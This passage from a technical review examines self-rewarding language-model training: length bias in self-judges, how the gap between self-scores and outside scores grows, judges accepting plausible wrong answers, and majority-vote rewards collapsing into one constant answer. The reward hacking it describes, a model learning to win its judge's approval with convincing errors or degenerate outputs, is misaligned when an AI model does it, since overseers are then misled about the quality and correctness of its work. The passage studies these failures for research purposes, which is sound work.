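Without length control, responses grew by only 5% in this round, compared with 42% and 64% in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. The Meta-Rewarding experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose responses already averaged 1,899 characters, while M1 had been trained on human-written responses and initially wrote much shorter ones. This difference may explain the slower growth, but the two experiments also differ in model size and earlier training.

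The full Meta-Rewarding procedure needed stronger length control than the baseline. With $\rho = 0.3$, its mean response length still rose in round 4, from 2,064 to 2,127 characters, and only $\rho = 0.4$ brought it down to 2,003. Training the judge on its own judgments may have tied its scores more closely to length, but the team did not test this. Later self-judging methods also control length. In *SERL* (2025), a model compares its own responses in pairs and earns more reward when the winning response is shorter.

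The table has no mean self-scores for any version, so the experiment shows how length affects outside scores but doesn't measure the score gap. The judge also drifted in the first two rounds of Meta-Rewarding, even though mean response length stayed near 2,000 characters.

### How judges and humans value length

A longer response may deserve a higher score because it covers more of the question. Length growth widens the gap only if the judge rewards it more than outside raters do. Suppose 100 extra characters raise the self-score by $a$ points and the outside score by $b$ points, with both on one scale. If mean length grows by $\Delta L$ hundred characters, it adds

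$$
(a - b)\,\Delta L
$$

to the gap. With $a = 0.03$ and $b = 0.01$, an increase of 1,000 characters widens the gap by 0.2 points. If outside raters value the extra detail as much as the judge does, the same increase adds nothing.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared the preferences of judges and humans directly. They collected 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better response or a tie on five criteria, including relevance, truthfulness and overall quality. Twelve models then judged the same pairs in both orders. On average, the models favoured the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and the humans in 60.2%. The excess varied considerably between judges:

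| Judge | Excess preference for the longer response, all languages | English only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 points | +14.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +9.9 | +10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +9.4 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.8 | +10.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | +0.7 |

The same growth in length could therefore be a warning sign with one judge and mean little with another. Language also matters, since in Hindi the human annotators favoured longer responses more often than the judges did, by 2.8 points on average. A low figure doesn't always indicate a good judge, either. Phi-4-mini produced a usable verdict in only 62.7% of cases, and those verdicts agreed poorly with human ones.

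The judges' excess preference also depended on how much the lengths differed. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the two lengths differed by less than 25%, and +9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. M3's responses were on average 2.3 times as long as M1's, so comparisons of the two would often fall in the range where judges and humans differ most. Responses from neighbouring rounds are closer in length, so judges and humans should differ less when comparing them.

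Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content vary together in their data, so the excess may partly reflect a preference for something else that long responses contain. One annotator labelled each pair and a second person then reviewed it, so there is no measure of how often humans would disagree with each other. The judges also compared pairs instead of giving scores, so these percentages cannot be converted into points of self-score. A researcher would have to measure $a$ and $b$ for the particular judge and outside raters.

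If the model's own judge and the outside raters overvalue length equally, the gap between their scores stays constant while the responses become padded. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) show that an automatic outside judge can easily share this bias. They used reinforcement learning to train models on a reward that measured only how close a response came to a target length. On three datasets, simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred these models' responses to the starting model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. Models trained with an ordinary reward model won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. Training on length probably did more than add words, because the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons.

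### Gaps that grow while responses shrink

Some judges prefer short responses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer about 2.8 times as long as the concise one. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or long. An older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, showed the opposite bias and chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. A language model trained against such a judge could write shorter and shorter responses while the gap grew.

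Similarly, in Zhou's self-play experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average as the gap widened.

Limiting length does not remove the problem either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a frozen reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at their original levels in runs without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when one feature that the reward model scores highly is suppressed, training reinforces others correlated with it.

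This experiment had no self-judging, but a self-rewarding run with length control could fail in the same way. Researchers who add such a control should check whether other features of the new model's responses have changed, such as expressed confidence or agreement with the user. Scoring a fixed set of old responses is not enough, because the new model may write kinds of responses that are rare in that set.

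### Comparing responses of equal length

To find out how much of a rise in self-scores goes with length, researchers can sort the responses from two rounds into bands of similar length and compare scores within each band. Singhal and colleagues used bands 20 tokens wide. They weighted the score change in each band by the number of responses in it:

$$
\text{growth at equal length} = \sum_h w_h\,\big(\bar s_h^{\,\text{new}} - \bar s_h^{\,\text{old}}\big)
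$$

Here $\bar s_h$ is the mean score in band $h$, and $w_h$ is the band's share of all responses from both rounds. In their experiments with frozen reward models, this figure was 2% of the total increase in reward on a dataset of general questions, 27% on assistant conversations and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from a shift towards longer responses.

Analyzing the score gap requires the same calculation for the outside scores. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes 400 responses from each round, a frozen judge and both scores on one scale.

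| Length in characters | Responses, old → new | Self-score, old → new | Outside score, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 200 → 50 | 3.6 → 3.7 | 3.4 → 3.4 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 150 → 150 | 4.0 → 4.1 | 3.6 → 3.6 |
| Over 2,000 | 50 → 200 | 4.4 → 4.5 | 3.8 → 3.8 |
| All | 400 → 400 | 3.85 → 4.25 | 3.525 → 3.675 |

The mean self-score rises by 0.40 points, with 0.30 coming from the shift to longer responses and 0.10 from higher scores within the length bands. The outside score rises by 0.15, all from the shift, so the gap grows by 0.25. The judge's extra reward for length accounts for 0.15 of this growth, and the other 0.10 has some other cause. Self-scores alone would overstate the role of length, because the outside raters also give longer responses some credit.

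The test uses a frozen judge because, if each round's own judge supplied the scores, a judge that became more lenient overall would raise scores in every band, which would look like growth unrelated to length. Running the test with both the frozen judge and the newest one shows whether judge drift is larger for long responses.

The test works only where the two rounds overlap in length. On the dataset where Singhal and colleagues measured 2%, mean length had risen from 100 to 230 tokens, so few responses were close enough in length to compare. They therefore repeated the test with a model kept closer to its starting point during training, and the share rose to 15%. In a self-rewarding run, researchers could fill the empty length bands by asking the earlier model for more detail, though those responses may differ from the ones a model writes after learning to write at length.

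Prompts can distort the comparison as well. In an early round, a model may write over 2,000 characters only for difficult questions, but later it may do so for almost any question. The same length band would then contain different questions in the two rounds. To avoid this, evaluators can sample several responses per prompt in each round, then compare responses across rounds that answer the same prompt and have similar lengths.

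## What happens to the gap when answers can be checked?

If a question has a single correct answer, a script can compute the outside score by comparing the model's final answer with a key. This check ignores length and style, so they can't bias it as they can bias a judge. The mean outside score is then the model's accuracy. If the judge also marks answers right or wrong, the mean self-score is the share of answers it accepts, and the gap is the difference between the two shares, so neither score has to be converted to another scale.

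### A model that grades its own arithmetic

Zhou's July 2026 preprint, whose frozen-judge test came up earlier, measures the gap in this way using questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, answered the questions and judged the answers. Each round had three steps.

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions. It may return only a final answer and a short trace of its working, with its reasoning mode switched off.
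2. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the key, and a grade of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance. The prompt tells the judge to be strict and to solve the problem independently, but the judge can write at most 256 tokens.
3. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, with an accepted answer as the winner and a rejected one as the loser.

A script then checked the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 71.6% of its answers, and 20.9% of all its answers were correct. After training, it accepted 93.8%, averaged over three runs, and 20.2% of all its answers were correct. The gap grew from 50.7 to 73.5 percentage points, so more than two thirds of the final gap existed before training.

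### The size of the gap and its limit

Let $A$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts correct answers at a rate of $1 - m$ and wrong ones at a rate of $f$, so the share of all answers it accepts is

$$
p = A(1 - m) + (1 - A)f
$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$
G = p - A = (1 - A)f - A\,m
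$$

Wrong answers that the judge accepts widen the gap, and correct answers that it rejects narrow it. Zhou's figures for the untrained model are $A = 0.209$, $f = 0.651$ and $m = 0.036$. The formula gives $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.507$, which matches the measured gap. After training, the run with the least inflation had $f = 0.906$ and $m = 0.035$, which gives a gap of about 0.72, slightly below the three-run average. The false-negative rate $m$ barely changed, so almost all of the growth came from wrong answers that the judge newly accepted.

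Since $f$ cannot exceed 1 and $m$ cannot be negative, the formula also gives the ceiling mentioned earlier, $1 - A$. Zhou calculates this ceiling from the accuracy before training and compares it with the gap after training.

| Setting | Accuracy before | Limit | Gap after | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8B model, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
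| 4B model, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The bound holds by arithmetic if $A$ is the current accuracy, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The informative result is the size of the gap relative to the bound, which was about 93% in the first row. The gap in the third row is small because the model made few mistakes, but its judge still accepted more than half of them. The gap alone doesn't show this, so researchers should also report the false-positive rate.

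### Why acceptance rose

The frozen judge graded wrong answers from before and after training on a fixed subset of 128 test questions. The share it accepted, its false-positive rate, rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. After training, the 4-billion model answered 29.9% of these questions correctly. A judge that accepts 89% of wrong answers and about 96% of correct ones would accept 91% of that model's answers overall, close to the reported 90.9%. Changes in the answers are therefore enough to explain the rise without any judge drift.

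In the control runs, where winners were chosen using the answer key, the gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, acceptance rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat, so the verdicts caused the inflation. But even correct labels added only three points of accuracy, so there was little to gain in this setting, and the flat accuracy under self-judging is weak evidence that self-judging cannot teach a model anything.

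Zhou also extended training to five rounds, with three runs on the 128 questions. Acceptance climbed to about 0.9 and stayed there. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.024, with a standard deviation of 0.035, which is not a detectable change.

The inflation does not occur in every run. Google's Gemma-3-12B was both writer and judge in five runs that differed only in their random seed. In three of them, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points and the gap widened from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. Gemma's answers became longer in the three inflated runs, whereas the wrong answers that Qwen's judge accepted became shorter, so length would have been a misleading sign of inflation in at least one of the two families.

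### Errors that convince other judges

Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to unrelated judges, again without training them. If self-preference had caused the rise, it would not have appeared with these judges too. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run with the least inflation.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
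| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the model had learned more than the quirks of its own judge. But Llama's acceptance rate rose by 9 points and the model's own by 26, which suggests that part of the effect was specific to Qwen. This run probably understates how often Llama accepts wrong answers. Averaged over three runs, the panel that requires all three judges to agree accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, so Llama's average must have been at least that high.

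Zhou suggests that the judges share errors because they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training would then make wrong answers more plausible, so all these judges would accept more of them. Combining several such judges doesn't remove the problem. When Zhou used the three-judge panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

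### Judges that answer first

A judge might accept wrong answers because it can't solve the problems, or because seeing the model's answer influences it. Zhou separated these explanations by changing the judging procedure. One prompt told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the model's when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Another version made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and accept only a match. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

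A judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 93% of them when it could not see the other answer, so the limit is 7%. The recomputing judge's rate was 71.9%, about ten times as high, so it cannot have been working independently, regardless of its prompt. A Llama judge improved in the same way, with a false-positive rate of 3.5% once it had to answer first.

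Some of the improvement may come from longer working rather than from the order of the steps. The same Qwen model answered only a fifth of the test questions correctly when it had to give an answer without showing any working. A judge that gets over 90% right has presumably worked through each problem at some length, while the ordinary judge had only 256 tokens.

Zhou then trained the model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This closed the gap, but the model's accuracy at arithmetic still did not rise.

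### How far the result extends

Zhou designed the main experiment to provoke the failure. Suppressing the model's reasoning lowered its accuracy to about 20%, which left many wrong answers that training could make convincing. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the gap was only 0.086, measured in a single run, and on TruthfulQA the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. Most runs had two rounds, and the reported changes appear to come from a single DPO update. The paper is a single-author preprint, and many of its comparisons rest on 128 questions.

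Large gaps can also occur with normal reasoning if the task is hard enough. Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for 120 recent coding problems from LiveCodeBench, and about 30% passed the unit tests. The model accepted 44.5% of its wrong programs, which produced a gap of 0.275 before any training.

Zhou also measured how much the gap grows on the same coding problems when responses are chosen by self-score. With one program per problem, the gap was 0.20 (lower than 0.275 because it also counts programs without a readable verdict). When the judge chose among 16 programs, the gap rose to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. For some judges, the wording of the prompt changed the gap even more. On the same 1,920 programs, a Llama judge's gap was −0.106 with a strict prompt and +0.722 with a lenient one.

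Having judges solve the coding problems before scoring answers helped only the judges that could solve them. The gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

A self-rewarding method can have the model answer each question many times and reward the most common answer, instead of asking it for a verdict. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) call their version Self-Rewarded Training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems. An answer earned a self-score of 1 if it matched the most common answer to its problem and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning then updated the model. Each step is therefore a complete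 round, and a run has hundreds of rounds.

The model was trained with Self-Rewarded Training on three sets of problems separately, then tested on recent competition problems it had not trained on. For comparison, other models were trained on the true answers. At its peak, Self-Rewarded Training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy for all three sets. For two of them, it reached about the same peak as training on true answers.

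On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, test accuracy rose at first about as fast as with true answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The self-score jumped at the same time, and the model's output probabilities moved sharply away from those of the starting model. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent words and the final answer 1. Accuracy also fell on MATH, one of the other sets, after more than two passes through the data.

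*Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports a sharp decline for three Qwen models trained on MATH with majority rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. In one, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for an unrelated question about a wheel, and both responses earned the full reward. The model could evidently still do at least some of the science, but its final answers no longer depended on its working.

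### Why one answer to every question earns full marks

If $n_a$ of the $n$ responses to a problem give answer $a$, the mean self-score for that problem is

$$
\bar r = \frac{\max_a n_a}{n}
$$

The mean self-score depends only on the size of the largest group of matching answers, not on whether that answer is correct. If 20 of 32 responses give the correct answer, the mean self-score is 0.625, but if all 32 give the answer 1, it is 1.0 even when 1 is wrong.

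Giving the same answer to every problem earns the maximum reward, but so would solving every problem correctly. The constant answer may be much easier to learn for a model that can't reliably solve hard problems. This could explain why the collapse came sooner on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems. Shafayat and colleagues tested the idea by training only on the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy did not collapse during three passes through that data, and the self-score quickly settled near 0.9.

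The constant answer earns the reward only because the majority is recalculated as the model changes. When the majority answers were taken from the starting model and kept fixed, training remained stable and accuracy was about as good. Under those fixed answers, a model that answered 1 to everything would have lost the reward on nearly every problem.

### Why the early steps help

Rewarding the majority makes the most common answer more common still. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse this as a sharpening of what the model already prefers. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to a problem, and let $\beta$ control how closely training must stay to the current model. If training ran to its optimum with the majority held fixed, the new probability would be

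$$
p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}
$$

With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.4 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. A real training step changes the probability by less than this. The probability approaches 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves.

Accuracy can rise considerably in this process. In an invented set of problems, the model's most common answer is correct for 70% of them, and the model gives that answer with probability 0.6. For the other 30%, its most common answer is wrong and has probability 0.5, while the correct answer has probability 0.2.

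| Stage | Self-score | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Original majority answer every time | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Same answer to every problem | 1.00 | near 0 | near 1 |

The gap more than triples between the first two stages, while accuracy rises by 22 points. With this kind of reward, the gap can therefore grow even as the model improves.

Sharpening alone doesn't lead to the last stage, in which accuracy collapses. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes, and accuracy would then level off at 0.70. For accuracy to collapse, training on some problems must change the majority answers to others, which can happen because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

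The same sharing can also correct answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the weight changes that majority labels and true labels would produce from the same responses. For five models at the start of training, the two changes pointed in the same direction within measurement error. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. They estimated that the update from majority labels still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems.

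Wilson and colleagues explain this by how errors add up. If 100 wrong labels push the weights with equal force but in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about 10 times as strong as a single label's, compared with 100 times if they all push in the same direction. Correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered errors. Flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length changed it.

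A tendency to answer 1 everywhere would be an error common to all problems, so a larger batch could not average it out. The measurements by Wilson and colleagues fit the early gains well, but they don't follow a run into collapse. The agreement between the two kinds of label is also only local. It held at every checkpoint they examined, but the model trained on true answers still finished with more accurate majority answers on new problems.

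### Three measures of confident mistakes

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, attribute the failure to overly generous rewards for confident mistakes. (This is a different team from the one that introduced Self-Rewarding.) For response $i$, let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ the reward that an answer key would give, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward implied by the model's own distribution of answers. Their measures, with averages over $G$ responses, are

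$$
\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad
\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|, \qquad
\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{A}{1 - A}
$$

Reward noise is the average size of the errors. Self-feedback bias is 1 when the reward depends entirely on the model's own answers, as in a plain majority vote. The last measure describes the direction of the errors. FN is the average reward withheld from correct responses, FP is the average reward wrongly given to incorrect ones, and $A$ is again accuracy. The measure is zero if errors affect correct and incorrect responses equally often, in which case FN/FP equals $A/(1-A)$, and negative if the errors lean towards too much reward.

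The score gap is the share of all responses that are wrong but rewarded (FP) minus the share that are correct but unrewarded (FN). In the invented example, wrong majority answers make FP 15% and FN 6% at the start, so the gap is 0.09 and the noise, which is FP plus FN, is 0.21. FN/FP is 0.40, compared with 0.92 for evenly spread errors, so the symmetry measure is −0.52. Once the model always gives the majority answer, every correct response is rewarded, but 30% of responses are wrong and rewarded. Noise rises to 0.30, and the symmetry measure falls to −2.33. Noise can be high when the gap is small because the two kinds of error partly cancel in the gap.

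Yuan, Wang and colleagues tested which property causes the damage by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic and deliberately corrupting its true rewards. More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond some level training collapsed. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from correct ones, because it pushes the model towards wrong answers rather than only weakening the push towards correct ones. Tying the reward more closely to the model's own predictions strengthened learning when the majority answer was right and made the errors worse when it was wrong.

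The team also compared verdicts with votes directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with several rewards and tested it on six sets of math problems. The table shows average accuracy and the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
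| Majority answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Model's own verdict | 13.4% | 22.5% |

Majority rewards raised average accuracy but reduced the range of problems the model could solve at all, as expected from sharpening. Self-judging halved average accuracy. Training on verdicts for longer and on harder problems can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, which stayed flat in Zhou's experiment. The best label-free method in the comparison used votes from two models instead of one and reached 37.5%.

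### Rewards based on confidence

Other methods reward a response for the model's confidence in it. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, He and colleagues compared majority voting with four such rewards. They tuned the training settings separately for each reward, but nearly all versions eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

A longer version of the paper describes how the methods failed in different ways. One method rewards the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the product, so the model wrote shorter and shorter answers. Two methods reward low average uncertainty per token. Repeating a predictable phrase lowers that average, so the model padded its responses with repetition. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which rewards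 token predictions that are far from uniform.

With majority rewards, He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps when training on 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong even improved accuracy on a separate competition test. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it responds in general, whereas a large set pushes it towards a rule that applies everywhere.

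How soon training collapsed also depended on the starting model. For each model, He and colleagues recorded the collapse step, at which fewer than 1% of majority rewards agreed with the true ones. It ranged from step 34 for OLMo-2-7B to step 383 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also tended to gain more from training on true answers. The researchers present the collapse step as a test that needs no answer key, but checking whether rewards agree with the true ones requires one.

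### Immediate and delayed gaps

In Zhou's experiment, the gap was large before training, widened with the first update and then stayed wide while accuracy remained flat. In Self-Rewarded Training on DAPO, accuracy first rose about as much as it did when training with true answers, and the severe gap opened hundreds of steps later. The difference can't be attributed to the type of reward alone, because the experiments also differed in length and in how much the model could improve. Zhou used 128 questions per round and a format in which even training with true answers added only three points.

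How hard it is to check an answer may matter more than whether the reward is a verdict or a vote. He and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models on their own verdicts in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes a little arithmetic. The verdicts became less accurate until about step 200, as the model began to exploit the judge, and then recovered. True accuracy kept rising, and both models did better than when trained with a confidence reward. In Zhou's word problems, checking an answer meant solving the problem again, which the ordinary judge evidently did not do.

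A gap that appears late is easier to miss. An audit of the DAPO run at step 300 would have shown the model improving about as fast as one trained on true answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on different test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so they could tell when to stop by checking accuracy throughout training on a small set of labelled problems (1% of DAPO).

Without labels, the level of the self-score is a poor warning of collapse. It settled near 0.9 on the easy problems and approached its maximum in training on 30 competition problems, but accuracy held up both times. The DAPO collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the self-score and in the model's distance from its starting point, though accuracy was already falling by then.

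## Does a model judge better or worse after more rounds?

A judge whose scores have drifted upward can still train a model well, because DPO uses only the order of the responses to a prompt. The table shows invented scores from four judges for the same three responses.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Score gap | Training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside score | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | | |
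| Accurate judge | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0 | A over C |
| Lenient judge | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.8 | A over C |
| Very lenient judge | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 1.5 | A or B over C |
| Judge misled by C | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 0.6 | C over B |

The lenient judge overrates every response by 0.8 points but still produces the same training pair as the accurate judge. The very lenient judge would add 1.8 points to each response, but the scale stops at 5, so A and B tie and the weaker one may be chosen as the winner. The last judge overrates only C, perhaps because C sounds confident. Its score gap is smaller than the lenient judge's, but it trains the model to write more like the worst response.

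A judge can also misorder pairs fairly often and still be useful. At the first step of DPO, every pair has the same weight. If a judge orders a share $a$ of the pairs correctly and its errors are unrelated, each wrong pair roughly cancels a right one, leaving a net push of $2a - 1$ in the right direction. The net push is 0.6 at 80% accuracy, 0.2 at 60% and zero at 50%. Errors that follow a pattern, such as favoring confident language, do not cancel, so the model can learn the pattern even from a highly accurate judge.

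### Agreement with humans in Self-Rewarding

Yuan and colleagues tested each round's judge on held-out prompts from Open Assistant, for which humans had ranked several responses. The first column of figures is for a model trained only on human-written responses, without the judging examples.

| Measure | No judging examples | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the human order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
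| Perfect scores given to the response humans ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Prompts with the complete human order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the judging examples, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings and which raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of training on self-scores then added 3.0 points without any new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions in general, it also gets better at following the instruction to grade.

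The test covers only about 190 prompts, or roughly 500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The 3-point rise could therefore be due to chance, but a large decline in judging ability over these rounds is unlikely.

A perfect score was only weak evidence that a response was the best available. Humans had ranked 43.2% of the responses that M3 scored as perfect first among the responses to their prompt. Random picks would give about 35%, since prompts had an average of 2.85 responses. This percentage also depends on how lenient the judge is, because only one response per prompt can rank first. If a judge gives more perfect scores, its percentage will move towards 35% even if it still orders the responses well.

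Ties may make the accuracy look better than it was. In its simplest form, Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the reverse order. If M3 had ordered 81.7% of all pairs correctly, the correlation would be at least about 0.63, twice the reported figure. A plausible explanation is that the judge gave many pairs equal scores and the accuracy calculation excluded them.

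The test also used the same human-written responses in every round. The table therefore doesn't show how well M3 ranks its own responses, which a further round would train on.

### Outside scores in Self-Rewarding

The responses improved by most outside measures. When GPT-4 compared responses to 256 prompts, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of them and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, the score rose from 6.78 for M1 to 7.01 for M2 and 7.25 for M3.

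In the blind human comparison on 50 instructions, later models also beat the model trained without judging examples by larger margins. But the three raters were among the paper's authors, and M3's much longer responses may have let them identify it. A win rate from only 50 instructions also has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a large improvement over the baseline than of how M2 and M3 rank.

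Tests with answer keys showed no such improvement. From M1 to M3, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge (science questions), from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions (factual questions). It stayed at about 69% on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. Yuan and colleagues had expected little change or a small drop, because their training prompts had little to do with these tests. The rubric also had no criterion for correctness, so its scores did little to reward accuracy.

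### Agreement with GPT-4 and humans in Meta-Rewarding

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares Meta-Rewarding over four rounds with a self-rewarding baseline that has length control but no judge training. Each cell lists the baseline first and Meta-Rewarding second. Both agreement figures count a tie as half.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Agreement with GPT-4, self-chosen pairs | Agreement with humans |
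|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| After judging examples | 25.5% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% / 27.9% | 55.2% / 60.1% | 63.0% / 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% / 32.7% | 54.9% / 61.6% | 64.1% / 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% / 35.5% | 61.1% / 63.4% | 60.2% / 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% / 39.4% | 64.4% / 64.5% | 61.5% / 63.0% |

The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, which is the strongest evidence in either 2024 paper that self-judging can improve responses. Longer responses cannot explain much of the gain, since mean length rose by only about 5%. Self-judging also did better than one outside judge. When scores from Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, replaced the self-scores in round 1, the win rate was 24.6% instead of 27.9%, perhaps because Starling-RM-34B gave long responses higher scores.

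For the self-chosen pairs, each judge scored seven responses from the original model to every prompt and picked the best and the worst. GPT-4 then compared the two. Judge training gave Meta-Rewarding a clear lead in round 2, but by round 4 the baseline was within 0.1 points of it. Without ties, the round 4 figures were 78.4% for the baseline and 79.3% for Meta-Rewarding. A model can evidently get better at telling good responses of this kind from bad ones without any training on judgments.

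The judges did worse when GPT-4 selected the pairs. On 170 pairs for which GPT-4's preference was consistent, agreement in round 4 was 57.4% for Meta-Rewarding and 53.0% for the baseline, compared with 56.0% for the original model. These differences are too small to interpret with so few pairs. Agreement was low partly because each pair consisted of two random responses, which are usually closer in quality than the best and worst of seven.

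The judge's agreement with humans peaked at 66.6% in round 2, then fell to 63.0%, close to the original model's 62.8%. The team suspects the model's responses had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. If so, the judge may have improved on its own responses but not on human-written ones. The team also trained the judge only in the first two rounds, so the later decline may have come from DPO on responses alone.

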